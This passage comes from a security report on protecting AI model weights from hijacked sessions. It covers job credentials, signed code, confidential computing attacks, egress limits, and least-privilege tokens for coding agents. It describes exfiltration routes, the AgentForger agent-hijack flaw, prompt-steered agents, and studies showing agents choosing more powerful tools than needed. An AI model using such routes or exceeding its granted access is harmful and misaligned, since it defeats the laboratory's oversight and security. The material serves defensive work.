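2. The scheduler checks that the researcher belongs to a project that uses this checkpoint.
3. It gives the job a short-lived credential that records the job number, the researcher, the program's hash and the checkpoint.
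4. The weight store checks the credential and releases only that checkpoint.
5. The scheduler renews the credential while the job runs and stops when the job ends.

Renewing short-lived tokens lets a training run continue for weeks without a permanent key. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running jobs on clusters, can already issue tokens tied to a single running workload.

Say the laboratory has 200 checkpoints, divided equally among ten projects. A malicious job can now read one checkpoint instead of 200. The intruder can still submit 20 jobs and read every checkpoint in the researcher's project, but can't read those in the other nine projects, and the log records one person opening 20 checkpoints in an afternoon.

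Giving jobs separate identities achieves little if they share a disk. Projects also need their own storage, keys and network routes, and the cluster has to clear an accelerator's memory before another project uses it. At SL3, RAND recommends that machines holding weights or their encryption keys not run anything less secure.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, goes much further. It puts everything that handles the most sensitive weights into "Weight Enclaves", closed-off parts of a network that itself has no outside connections. Training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings happen inside an enclave. Other work, including experiments that AI models run themselves, stays outside.

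### Running only reviewed code

A job's identity determines which checkpoint its program can read, but not what the program does with the data, so the company also has to control which code runs. After a review, the build system signs the program's hash, and the cluster runs only programs with a valid signature. An intruder with a researcher's session can write a program that copies weights, but can't run it on the cluster until somebody else has approved it.

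RAND's SL3 benchmark requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. RAND warns that a "force submit" button or direct access to the files could bypass this rule. SL4 adds a delay, for example 24 hours, before changes to the code that gives access to the weights take effect. The delay is meant to counter an attacker who controls several employees' devices and could use them to propose and approve a change overnight.

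Signing is harder for research code than for a finished product. Researchers write most machine-learning code in Python, which is read and run by a program called an interpreter. If the company signs only the interpreter, an intruder can still use it to run any script. The company also has to sign the scripts and their settings, which a researcher may change ten times a day. RAND also expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other software.

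Even fully reviewed programs can be dangerous in combination. One approved program might convert weights to another file format, and another might upload experiment results. If an intruder can feed the output of the first into the second, the two together send a copy of the model outside the facility. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. They see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware attests to the whole sequence of tasks. The alternative is to permit only larger, combined operations that someone has verified, both individually and together. That doesn't require new chips, but it makes the software harder to build.

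### Research without access to the weight files

RAND's SL3 benchmark gives nobody direct read access to any copy of the weights, including authorised users, and suggests three replacements:

| Interface | What a researcher can do | What an intruder with the researcher's session can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approved functions | Send text and receive text, or fine-tune the model through two fixed operations | Try to extract the weights through many permitted calls |
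| Any code, with limited output | Run any analysis on the weights and take out a small amount of data | Copy weights slowly, within the limit |
| Isolated room | Anything, on computers with no outside connection | Nothing, without getting into the room |

The two fine-tuning operations in the first row correspond to the two halves of a training step, and the weights stay on the server during both. In the first, the researcher sends inputs in numerical form and receives the results from the model's final layer. In the second, the researcher sends back gradients, which describe how those results should change, and receives the gradients for the inputs.

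Functions that give researchers limited access to the weights need careful design because one that looks harmless can reveal all of them. RAND's example is a function that returns a single weight given its position. At a million calls a second, an intruder could read a trillion weights in less than 12 days. It is just as risky to let researchers define their own loss function, the score that training tries to reduce, and see the result. An intruder could define the loss as the value of the first weight, then the second, and so on.

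RAND would let up to 100 people run arbitrary code with limited output, up to 50 use the isolated room, and up to 20 copy the weights. It acknowledges that much existing debugging and interpretability software does not work with any of the three interfaces, because it gives the user all the weights. A laboratory would have to rewrite those tools or have the people who need them work in the isolated room.

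### Keys, copies and readers

Encryption of stored weights usually has two layers. A random key *K* encrypts the checkpoint, and a master key *M*, which never leaves a separate key service, encrypts *K*. The weight store then holds

*E*(*K*, weights) and *E*(*M*, *K*)

where *E*(key, data) means the data encrypted with that key. A job that needs the checkpoint shows its identity to the key service, which decrypts *K* for it.

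If the two systems have different administrators, an intruder who hijacks a storage administrator's session can copy both encrypted items but can't read them. One who hijacks a key administrator's session can change who gets *K* but has no files to use it on. The separation fails if one identity provider administrator can join both groups. It also doesn't stop an intruder who submits a job that is allowed to have *K*, or who takes *K* from a running program, as the CircleCI intruder did with other keys.

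Each additional copy of the weights needs the same protection, because, as RAND points out, a less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. A laboratory with weights on laptops doesn't meet SL2, and at SL3 and above, researchers can't make their own copies. Practice may have been looser. In a May 2025 conference talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

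Once jobs have their own identities and researchers have their interfaces, no person needs standing permission to read the weight files. In the invented laboratory, the number of people with that permission would fall from 30 to zero. Anyone able to change the scheduler's rules, the key service's rules or the signed code could still reach the weights, but the company can require two-person approval for any such change. Somebody will occasionally have to make a full copy, for example for a new data centre, and RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each one.

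### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption stops protecting weights when a program loads them into memory, where an administrator of the server can usually read them. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted in memory too. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that the rest of the server's software can't read. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the purpose as separating who runs the chip, who secures it, and who controls the data.

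The server has to prove that it is running the right code before it gets the key. This is attestation again, applied to a server:

1. The processor records a hash of the code in the TEE and signs a report with a key built into the chip.
2. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with its list of approved programs.
3. It encrypts the weight key so that only this TEE can read it.
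4. The TEE decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the model's answers.

RAND included confidential computing in SL4, with stricter conditions. It calls for the key that encrypts the weights to be created inside the TEE and stored nowhere else, audited code that can't output the weights or the key, and protection against physical attacks. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was an important next step, though in 2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use on AI chips.

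Confidential computing is most useful when an intruder has hijacked a server administrator's session, because administering the machine no longer gives access to its protected memory. It doesn't help against an intruder who uses a researcher's session to run an approved program that leaks data.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell AI accelerators rely on a TEE in the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code. The draft standard, however, calls for accelerators that can shut out the rest of the server by themselves. Chip makers need years to add such features, so laboratories would have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

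#### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and the rest of the server. The first two worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, so it also works on the newest TEEs from Intel and AMD.

The interposer in TEE.fail passively records encrypted data. If a piece of data has few possible values, an attacker can still work out which encrypted pattern stands for which value and build a dictionary, as Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that TEEs changed significantly when vendors moved them from PC hardware to whole virtual machines on server processors.

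The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs under $1,000 and that there was no known use by real attackers. The researchers used it to extract secret keys, including some that sign attestation reports, from fully updated machines. The attack also affects Nvidia's confidential computing because, as SecurityWeek reports, it relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor as its trust anchor.

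Intel and AMD both said that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel said TEE.fail didn't change its earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gave much the same answer about another attack that requires access to the motherboard. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists December 2025 fixes, described as defence in depth, for a different flaw that also needed physical access.

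Schneier objects that physical access is the threat these environments are supposed to address. His objection is strong for a customer who rents servers, because the cloud provider's staff can open the machines. An interposer is less of a threat to a laboratory that guards its own building, and an intruder with only a hijacked session can't install one there.

Such an intruder could still benefit from the attack indirectly. Someone could buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key at home, and use it to sign a false report that the machine is running approved code. If the key service accepts reports from any genuine chip, an intruder whose hijacked session can reach the service might then obtain the weight key. The laboratory can block this by accepting reports only from chips in its own inventory, the same precaution it needs for laptops.

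Some attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD's server processors that exploits the way they set up memory routing at startup. It lets a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, and it succeeded every time in the researchers' tests. An intruder with deep enough control of a laboratory's server might therefore get around the trusted execution environment remotely, so confidential computing shouldn't be the only barrier between a server administrator and the weights.

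### How long it takes to copy a model

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. It works even if an intruder has defeated everything else, because a model is so large. Copying *S* bytes at *r* bits per second takes

*t* = 8*S* / *r* seconds

A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each is 2 TB, which gives the first row of this table:

| What the intruder copies | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
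|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2 TB | 44 hours | 185 days |
| All the weights, reduced to 4 bits each | 500 GB | 11 hours | 46 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit weights | 125 GB | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| A code archive | 2 GB | 2.7 minutes | 4.4 hours |

The second and third rows show why a company shouldn't rely on the first. RAND notes that models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight, so a thief can copy the weights at reduced precision. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", only some of which process each word, and RAND thinks even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the real one. At a tenth of the size, copying the weights at 1 Mbit/s takes 19 days instead of 185.

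The LastPass intruder downloaded backups for 34 days. If outgoing traffic were limited to 1 Mbit/s, a defender who took that long to respond could still stop an intruder from copying the full model, but not a version effectively a tenth of its size.

#### Many routes out

A limit on each connection is much weaker than a limit on total outbound traffic. An intruder who finds ten routes that each allow 1 Mbit/s can copy out the quarter of the 4-bit weights in 28 hours. Backups, logs, links to other data centres and the model's own answers can all serve as routes.

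At SL4, RAND therefore recommends limiting the total data transferred across all connections and enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry more. It suggests a ceiling of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, but says the right figure needs more research. For a 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 25 kbit/s, a fortieth of 1 Mbit/s. An intruder who used the whole allowance would need 15 months to copy even a quarter of the 4-bit weights.

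Totals also matter for the limited-output interface at SL3. RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with 50 accounts as an example. One hijacked account would need almost 42 years to copy the 4-bit version of the 2 TB model. All 50 together would need ten months, and a poisoned package could plausibly compromise many of them at once. Their combined quota is 600 GB a year, or 30 per cent of the full model, while RAND's own example of a safe total for this interface is less than 1 per cent. A company that adopts the quotas also needs a limit on their total.

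#### What the limit doesn't protect

Code is too small for egress limits to protect. At 1 Mbit/s, an intruder can copy the 2 GB archive in about four and a half hours. Under RAND's SL4 ceiling, the copy would take about a week, but a 10 KB file describing a training technique would still leave in about three seconds. An egress limit strict enough to protect such a file would also stop researchers from receiving their results.

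The limit must also leave room for legitimate output. A token, the unit of text a model produces, is about four bytes, so 1 Mbit/s carries about 30,000 tokens a second, which is probably enough for a few hundred researchers. A public service that sends 50 tokens a second to each of a million people at once needs 1.6 Gbit/s, and a thief with access to that connection could copy 2 TB in under three hours. The public service therefore relies mainly on a gateway that lets out only the model's answers to prevent theft.

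Thiergart and colleagues accept this restriction. Their limit assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and they call for other controls where that isn't true. They also suggest reducing the output, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or summarising results before they leave.

### RAND's measures by security level

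The benchmark adds these protections in stages, and each level includes everything in the levels below it:

| Level | Where the weights are | Who can use them, and how | Other main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mainly in standard cloud data centres | Relevant groups of employees | Encryption, and a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Only on servers | Relevant employees, with a hardware security key | Keys in a separate management system; searches for copies that break the rules |
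| SL3 | A few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | Only through copy-resistant interfaces; no permanent permissions | Several approvals for each full copy; frequent comparison of software with a trusted reference copy |
| SL4 | Physically separate systems | Through simple, specialised hardware | A hardware limit on all output; confidential computing |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-proof devices | Never alone | At most 50 GB a month out of the isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

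The special devices at SL5 would run and fine-tune a model but have no way to output its weights. They would work like the hardware that protects the internet's most important encryption keys. RAND considered this far more robust than its other proposals, but in 2024 it knew of no working example.

The largest change for hijacked sessions comes at SL3, where researchers can no longer open the weight file, so an intruder using a researcher's session can't open it either. Up to SL2, an intruder with the right researcher's session may be able to.

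### What the laboratories say they do

Anthropic described its protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter internal standard called ASL-3. It said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and a rule that employees' computers run only approved programs. It said it had also introduced "preliminary" egress limits, which it aimed to make low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed. Anthropic didn't disclose the limits in the announcement.

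The standard covers sophisticated attackers outside governments, and Anthropic listed more sophisticated insiders among the threats it still had to work on. An intruder with a researcher's live session falls somewhere between these two groups. In a longer report on the standard, Anthropic predicted that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

In a June 2024 description of its research infrastructure, OpenAI said that access to storage with sensitive weights needed approval from more than one person, and that its research network could send data only to a list of permitted internet addresses. An intruder who can use a permitted destination, such as a cloud service that anyone can rent, might get around this list but not Anthropic's cap on how much data can leave.

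The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead tied its recommended protection to RAND's security levels, with higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Outsiders can learn from it what protection the company thinks a model needs, but not which controls are running. All these statements predate the intrusions of 2026, and the companies may have changed a lot since.

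The published descriptions of AI companies' security controls are the companies' own accounts. Readers can't tell from them whether two-person authorisation covers every copy of the weights or only the main store, or whether an egress limit applies to one data centre or to all of them.

Outside assessments are scarce and informal. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. She stressed that none of this was public. She co-leads the task force behind the draft SL5 standard. This gives her unusual access to the laboratories' security staff, but also a reason to emphasise how much work remains. If she was right, researchers at several laboratories could still open weight files directly in 2025.

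A common standard would make the companies' claims easier to check. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, reports that NIST has released the first public draft of SP 800-239, which analyses threats and security gaps in data centres built for AI and proposes basic measures.

### The cost to research

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would slow people down. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. They disagreed just as strongly about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

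Strict isolation could seriously slow AI development. Thiergart, who wants much stronger security, thinks the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" at an AI company. The draft SL5 standard requires each enclave to stay in one building, and any data above the output limit has to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that training one model across several sites may prove infeasible under this rule. One speculative workaround is to carry training updates between sites once a day.

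The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, warns that monitoring methods used on ordinary company networks may not handle the volume of data in an AI data centre. Isolating a suspicious cluster is also expensive because its accelerators stop training while investigators look for the intruder.

RAND argues, however, that better interfaces can remove much of the conflict, because researchers can keep working on a model after they lose access to its file. Anthropic reports that it had to find out how data was leaving its systems to introduce its egress limits, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Neither has published a measurement of how much time researchers gain or lose.

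The research time lost to strict controls depends largely on how many people they cover. If the controls took up 10 per cent of each researcher's time, the invented laboratory would lose the equivalent of 40 full-time researchers by applying them to all 400 people who submit jobs, but only three by applying them just to the 30 who work directly with the most valuable checkpoints. The other 370 could continue to run ordinary experiments on smaller models, outside the protected part of the cluster.

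The 10 per cent is a guess, but a laboratory can measure part of it before adopting a limit. It could record how much data each project sends out of the cluster for a month, without blocking anything, and check which projects a proposed limit would have interrupted. If only two or three would have exceeded it, the laboratory can turn the limit on for everyone else and redesign those projects' tools before applying it to them.

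## Limiting coding agents that use a developer's access

A coding agent that runs with a developer's permissions can usually submit jobs to the training cluster if the developer can. What an intruder gains by steering the agent or taking over the account it runs under depends on how the agent got its access.

### Three ways to give an agent access

The simplest way for a coding agent to get a developer's access is through a **copied credential**. The developer pastes a token or API key into the agent's settings, or the agent finds one already on the laptop. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub. An agent that summarises the open issues in one repository needs only two read-only tools there. With an older type of GitHub token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the developer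 can open.

With a **connected account**, the developer approves access once on a consent screen, and the agent's provider stores a token for the code repository, email or chat service. The Codex connection that Hacktron used at OpenAI worked this way. The stored tokens never reach the laptop, so malware there can't copy them. But anyone who takes over the developer's account with the provider can have the agent use them all. One stolen session may therefore give access to the repository, the mailbox and the company chat, without a new login at any of them. Because the requests come from the provider's servers, the repository also can't check the developer's laptop or network address.

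A **delegated token** is a token that the company's login service issues for the agent, naming both the developer and the agent. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, argues that without such tokens, agents end up replaying the user's own token or holding a broad static key. Either way, the company loses the record of who did what.

### AgentForger

On July 23, 2026, the security company Zenity disclosed a flaw it named AgentForger in Agent Builder, ChatGPT's tool for making custom agents. If a logged-in employee clicked a malicious link, an attacker could create an agent under that employee's account. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), the agent could use every app the employee had already connected to ChatGPT, such as email, cloud storage, Slack and Teams.

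Three decisions about permissions made this possible:

- The new agent reused the employee's existing connections, and nobody had to consent again for this particular agent.
- Whoever created the agent could also set each app to "Never ask", which switched off the approval prompts.
- The agent could run on a schedule, so it kept its access after the employee had closed the page.

The forged agent could reach only the apps its victim had connected, so an employee who had connected only a calendar would have exposed only the calendar. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026) lists at least one connected app among the attack's requirements. Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents, therefore overstates the access a little when it says the agent "fully inherited the victim's identity". The overstatement matters little for someone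 who had connected email, chat and file storage.

Zenity reported the flaw on June 4, and OpenAI fixed it within four days. OpenAI says it will withdraw Agent Builder on November 30, 2026. A company can still check other agent platforms for the same three weaknesses. It can require separate consent for each new agent, let only an administrator turn off approvals, and make scheduled access expire.

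### A token that names the agent and the developer

A safer arrangement takes six steps:

1. The company registers the agent as an identity of its own, with a named owner and a list of the most it may ever do. It can then disable the agent without locking out the developer.
2. When a task begins, the agent sends the login service the developer's token and its own, and asks for a new one.
3. The login service issues a token that names both.
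4. It limits the token to one repository and to the operations the task needs.
5. The token expires within an hour, or when the task ends if that is sooner.
6. The agent can't approve its own changes, widen its own permissions, edit the approval rules or create new credentials.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the exchange in steps two and three. Their standard has the number RFC 8693. In simplified form, the new token might contain:

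```
{
  "sub":   "developer-212",
  "act":   { "sub": "coding-agent-7" },
  "aud":   "code-repository",
  "scope": "training-code:read training-code:propose",
  "exp":   "11:00"
}
```

In an RFC 8693 delegation token, the `sub` field identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, `act` identifies the agent, and `aud` identifies the service that should accept the token. The standard also covers impersonation, where the token identifies only the developer and the repository can't detect that an agent is involved. A vendor's claim to support RFC 8693 therefore doesn't show which kind of token a laboratory will get.

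Nor does the standard take care of step four. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can request, and receive, a token with more permissions than an earlier agent in the same chain had. The login service has to work out the limit itself:

granted = developer's permissions ∩ agent's maximum ∩ what the task needs

where ∩ means only what all the sets have in common. If the developer can read 50 repositories, the agent may use ten of them and the task needs one, the token opens that one, provided it is among the ten. When the agent passes part of the work to a second agent, the login service applies the formula again, with the first agent's token in place of the developer's permissions.

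The exchange also has to check which application the developer's first token was meant for. The login service should check for the agent's application, not the service the agent wants to reach next. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes checking for the wrong one as the most common configuration mistake. If an administrator gets around the resulting errors by switching the check off, the exchange may accept tokens meant for some other application. OpenAI's forum tokens caused a similar problem because ChatGPT also accepted them.

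Products don't yet record the agent in a uniform way. In an early internet draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent the agent across different types of token. A laboratory that buys from several vendors may find the names of both the agent and the developer in one service's logs, but only the developer's in another's.

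#### Counting the agent and its developer as one

Giving the agent its own identity can lead the repository to treat the developer as an independent reviewer of the agent's changes. An intruder using the developer's session could then approve a change that they had the agent write. The company should count the agent and the developer as one party and require approval from somebody else. The delegated token makes this rule easy to enforce because it contains both names.

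#### Access that outlasts its purpose

GitHub's one-hour tokens for chosen repositories already cover much of steps four and five, but an agent may need access for less than an hour. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a timeout setting in one file and has to carry the change over to a second. The agent needs the second file for only part of the job, but an ordinary sandbox would keep it accessible for the whole run. The paper's program, Portico, grants access to the file when the agent reaches that part and removes it afterwards. The agent can request only access that the task's rules already provide for, so an instruction planted in a document can't get it access to files outside those rules.

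### One change to a training script, under both designs

Suppose a developer in the hypothetical laboratory asks an agent to change how often a training script saves checkpoints. The developer can read 50 repositories, submit cluster jobs, and use email and chat.

If the agent inherits the developer's full session:

1. It starts on the laptop with the developer's permissions and stored credentials.
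2. It edits the script and submits a short cluster job to test the change.
3. It uploads the change to the repository under the developer's name.
4. Its access continues until the developer's sessions end.

With a token for the task:

1. The developer chooses the repository, and the login service issues a one-hour token.
2. The agent works in a sandbox that contains a copy of the code and no other credentials.
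3. It tests the script there on a small sample of data.
4. It proposes the change, and a second developer reviews it.
5. After approval, the build system signs the script and the scheduler runs it under the job's own identity. The agent never gets access to the cluster.

A hijacker who steers the agent, or steals what it holds, gains very different things:

| | Full session | Task token |
|---|---|---|
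| Code the hijacker can read | 50 repositories | One repository |
| Code the hijacker can change | Whatever the developer can, under the developer's name | A proposal in one repository, which someone else must approve |
| Cluster | Any job the developer may submit | Nothing |
| Email and chat | Everything the developer can open | Nothing |
| Duration | Until the sessions end, or longer if the hijacker creates a new key | At most an hour |
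| Name in the log | The developer's | The developer's and the agent's |

The one-hour limit does little to protect the code, since a hijacker can copy a repository in minutes. Reducing access from 50 repositories to one helps much more, unless the laboratory keeps all its code in a monorepo on GitHub, where read access covers everything. In that case, the laboratory could put only the directories the agent needs into the sandbox. A separate program would hold the repository token and turn the agent's edits into a proposed change, so a hijacked agent would never have the token or the rest of the code.

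Under either design, the hijacker can make a harmful change to the training script. With the task token, the changed script can run on the cluster only after a reviewer has checked it and missed the harmful change.

The hijacker may also want to send the script out of the company. Parkinson and colleagues propose a rule that no agent session may combine sensitive data, text from untrusted people, and a way to send data out or change things outside. The rule still applies after the agent loses access to the data, because what it read may remain in its working memory. In their simulation, a hijacked agent gained read access to eight private repositories, but the rule stopped it from publishing anything. They chose the simulation's settings to illustrate how the rule would work, so the result doesn't measure how well it would work.

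### How much access agents have today

Nobody has published figures for agents inside AI laboratories. The closest evidence comes from public code and one provider's usage data, and most of it shows what people wrote in settings files, not what the agents could reach.

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,265 automated GitHub workflows that use coding agents. An issue or a comment can start some of them. Of these, 85 per cent restrict who can start the agent, but only 19 per cent state what the agent's token may do. The other 81 per cent rely on a default, which may be narrow or broad. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found stated permission limits in 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files (about 0.5 per cent), compared with 33 per cent of ordinary GitHub workflows. The paper describes the first figure as only indicative because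 the method used to read the files was fragile.

The services that agents connect to are often no stricter. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this purpose. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) tested 7,973 tool servers on the internet:

| How the server checks callers | Share of servers |
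|---|---|
| No check at all | 40.55% |
| Login flows based on OAuth, the standard that RFC 8693 extends | 30.45% |
| A static token or API key | 29% |

Some of the open servers may offer only public information. The static tokens are a more likely problem for a laboratory, because they are bearer tokens that someone has to store near the agent.

Default settings also vary. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenCode normally allows every action inside the project folder but asks before leaving the folder or reading `.env` files, where developers often keep secrets. Codex has the opposite default.

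Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 80 per cent of the actions agents took through the company's public interface came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and that only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the 80 per cent includes agents with only one safeguard of any kind, and Claude made the classifications. A request to read a file may also look harmless even if it exposes a secret, which the company can't undo.

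Human approval seems to be a weak substitute for narrow permissions. Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, so they were still watching, but an interruption may come after the agent has read a sensitive file. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a vendor's figure that its users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts.

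### Which tasks need broad access

Many of the jobs that companies automate with agents need very little access. Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 38.4 per cent of the agent workflows they examined review code, 34.4 per cent sort issues and only 5.7 per cent write changes. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that an agent which labels issues has to read issues and add labels, but does not need a token that can upload code, edit workflows or approve changes. In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) give a working example from the KubeStellar project, where the agent's token covers only issues and the agent may add at most three labels. The usual objection to narrow permissions, that the agent keeps getting stuck and its user then grants it everything, is a reasonable worry about tasks that need wider access.

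Writing code is less predictable. An agent that fixes a failing build has to change files, and may discover while working that the fault is in another repository. A change to a shared library can require reading every project that uses it. Moving private code into a public repository breaks the rule against combining access to sensitive data with a way to send it outside, so Parkinson and colleagues propose that the owner approve an exception.

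The best data on the drawbacks of narrow permissions come from *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), which used invented office tasks from six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Limiting permissions by department reduced risk-weighted exposure by 27.9 per cent compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions. When a small language model also predicted what each task needed, the reduction rose to 84.4 per cent. However, 23 per cent of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and the 84.4 per cent includes those mistaken removals.

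A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly withheld a permission in 11 per cent of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42 per cent. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should block fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and be right about at least 90 per cent of the permissions it grants, but no setting met both conditions.

Agents with a 23 per cent failure rate can still be useful if they can request the missing permission and carry on. If each of the laboratory's 400 developers gives an agent five tasks a day, that is 2,000 tasks and 460 requests, or about one request per developer a day. The login service could grant the low-risk requests automatically, and the developer could confirm the others with a security key, which the agent can't tap. Long coding tasks would probably produce more requests than Noyan's office tasks. In Anthropic's data, requests for missing credentials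 or access accounted for 12 per cent of the times Claude Code stopped of its own accord, compared with 35 per cent for offering the user a choice of approaches. Many of those sessions presumably ran with the developer's own permissions, so the share of access requests would probably be higher at a stricter laboratory.

A company can't tell which permissions its agents need by looking at which ones they have used, because agents may choose more powerful tools than a task requires. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 situations where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful one more than 30 per cent of the time.

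Taking permissions away is more informative. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a program that runs a task with all the requested permissions, then removes them one at a time to see whether the agent can still finish. This can mislead when either of two permissions is enough for the task. The agent still finishes when either one is removed, so both look unnecessary, but it fails when both are removed. Such cases may be common. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds more than one smallest sufficient set of permissions for about 30 per cent of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and for 3.2 per cent of tasks in Google's. The alternatives always allow different operations, so the paper recommends showing them to whoever approves the access.

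When a task does need many repositories, a laboratory can let the agent read all of them while tightly restricting its other actions. An agent that updates a shared library could read all 50 repositories in a sandbox with no internet connection, and propose its changes to each project separately. A hijacker who steered the agent could read a lot of code, but would have no direct way to send it out and would need a reviewer to approve every change.

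## Testing the defences and judging whether they suffice

Report URI's logs recorded successful key registrations while its server was erasing the keys. OpenAI had chosen package settings that would have blocked the TanStack malware, but two laptops didn't have them yet. To find places where the right control has been chosen but is broken or missing, a laboratory has to try what an intruder would try, with permission, and record what happens.

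### Five tests

Whoever authorises the tests should name in writing the accounts, systems and dates involved, and a person who can stop the work at any hour. Testers don't need to touch real weights and can instead use a decoy checkpoint, a file of random numbers as large as the real one and stored under the same permissions. If the permissions differ, the results won't apply to the real checkpoint.

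Testing services that other companies run requires those companies' consent. That consent is worth seeking, because Hacktron got in through a forum that OpenAI's bounty programme had excluded.

| Question | Test | Evidence to keep | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a copied token work on a second device? | Copy a test account's cookies and command-line tokens to an outside machine and try every sensitive service for a day | Each service's answer, with the time | The weight store and identity provider refuse the first request; other services refuse within 10 minutes |
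| How long does a revoked session survive? | Revoke a test session and send a request every ten seconds | The longest survival at each service | 5 minutes at any service on a route to the weights; an hour elsewhere |
| Can an unapproved device connect? | Use a new, healthy laptop with a genuine account and security key, then try to enrol it | Refusals, and any new enrolment record | No access to code, cluster or weights, and no enrolment |
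| Can one person obtain the weights alone? | Have a researcher, then each kind of administrator, try to copy the decoy by any route | Every step, and the identity behind it | Nobody succeeds |
| Does anyone notice? | Run the other tests without telling the staff on duty | Times of the first action, the first alert, the first human response and the end of access | A person responds within an hour |

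The pass marks are matters of judgement. A 10-minute bound cookie can't meet the strict part of the first test, so the weight store and identity provider also need a device certificate or a network address rule. A laboratory that keeps its weights in a service where revoked tokens keep working for 90 minutes will fail the second test, and may have to shorten its tokens' lifetime or move the weights.

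The harm from a slow revocation depends on the egress limit. In 90 minutes an intruder can copy 675 GB at one gigabit per second, but only 675 MB at one megabit per second. The smaller amount is a negligible part of a large model but about a third of the 2 GB code archive.

The same reasoning gives a pass mark for noticing. The defence works if

time to notice + time to revoke < time to copy

At 100 Mbit/s, copying a quarter of the 4-bit weights takes 2.8 hours, so a response within an hour and a revocation within five minutes would be fast enough. Copying the code archive takes under three minutes, and no security team will respond that quickly, so for code the laboratory has to rely on the other four tests. Response time should be measured up to the moment a person responds, because an alert at LastPass took 18 days to reach the people who could act on it.

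#### How often to repeat a test

A few successful runs prove little. Suppose a service correctly refuses a copied token *n* times in a row. The highest failure rate *p* that is still consistent with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

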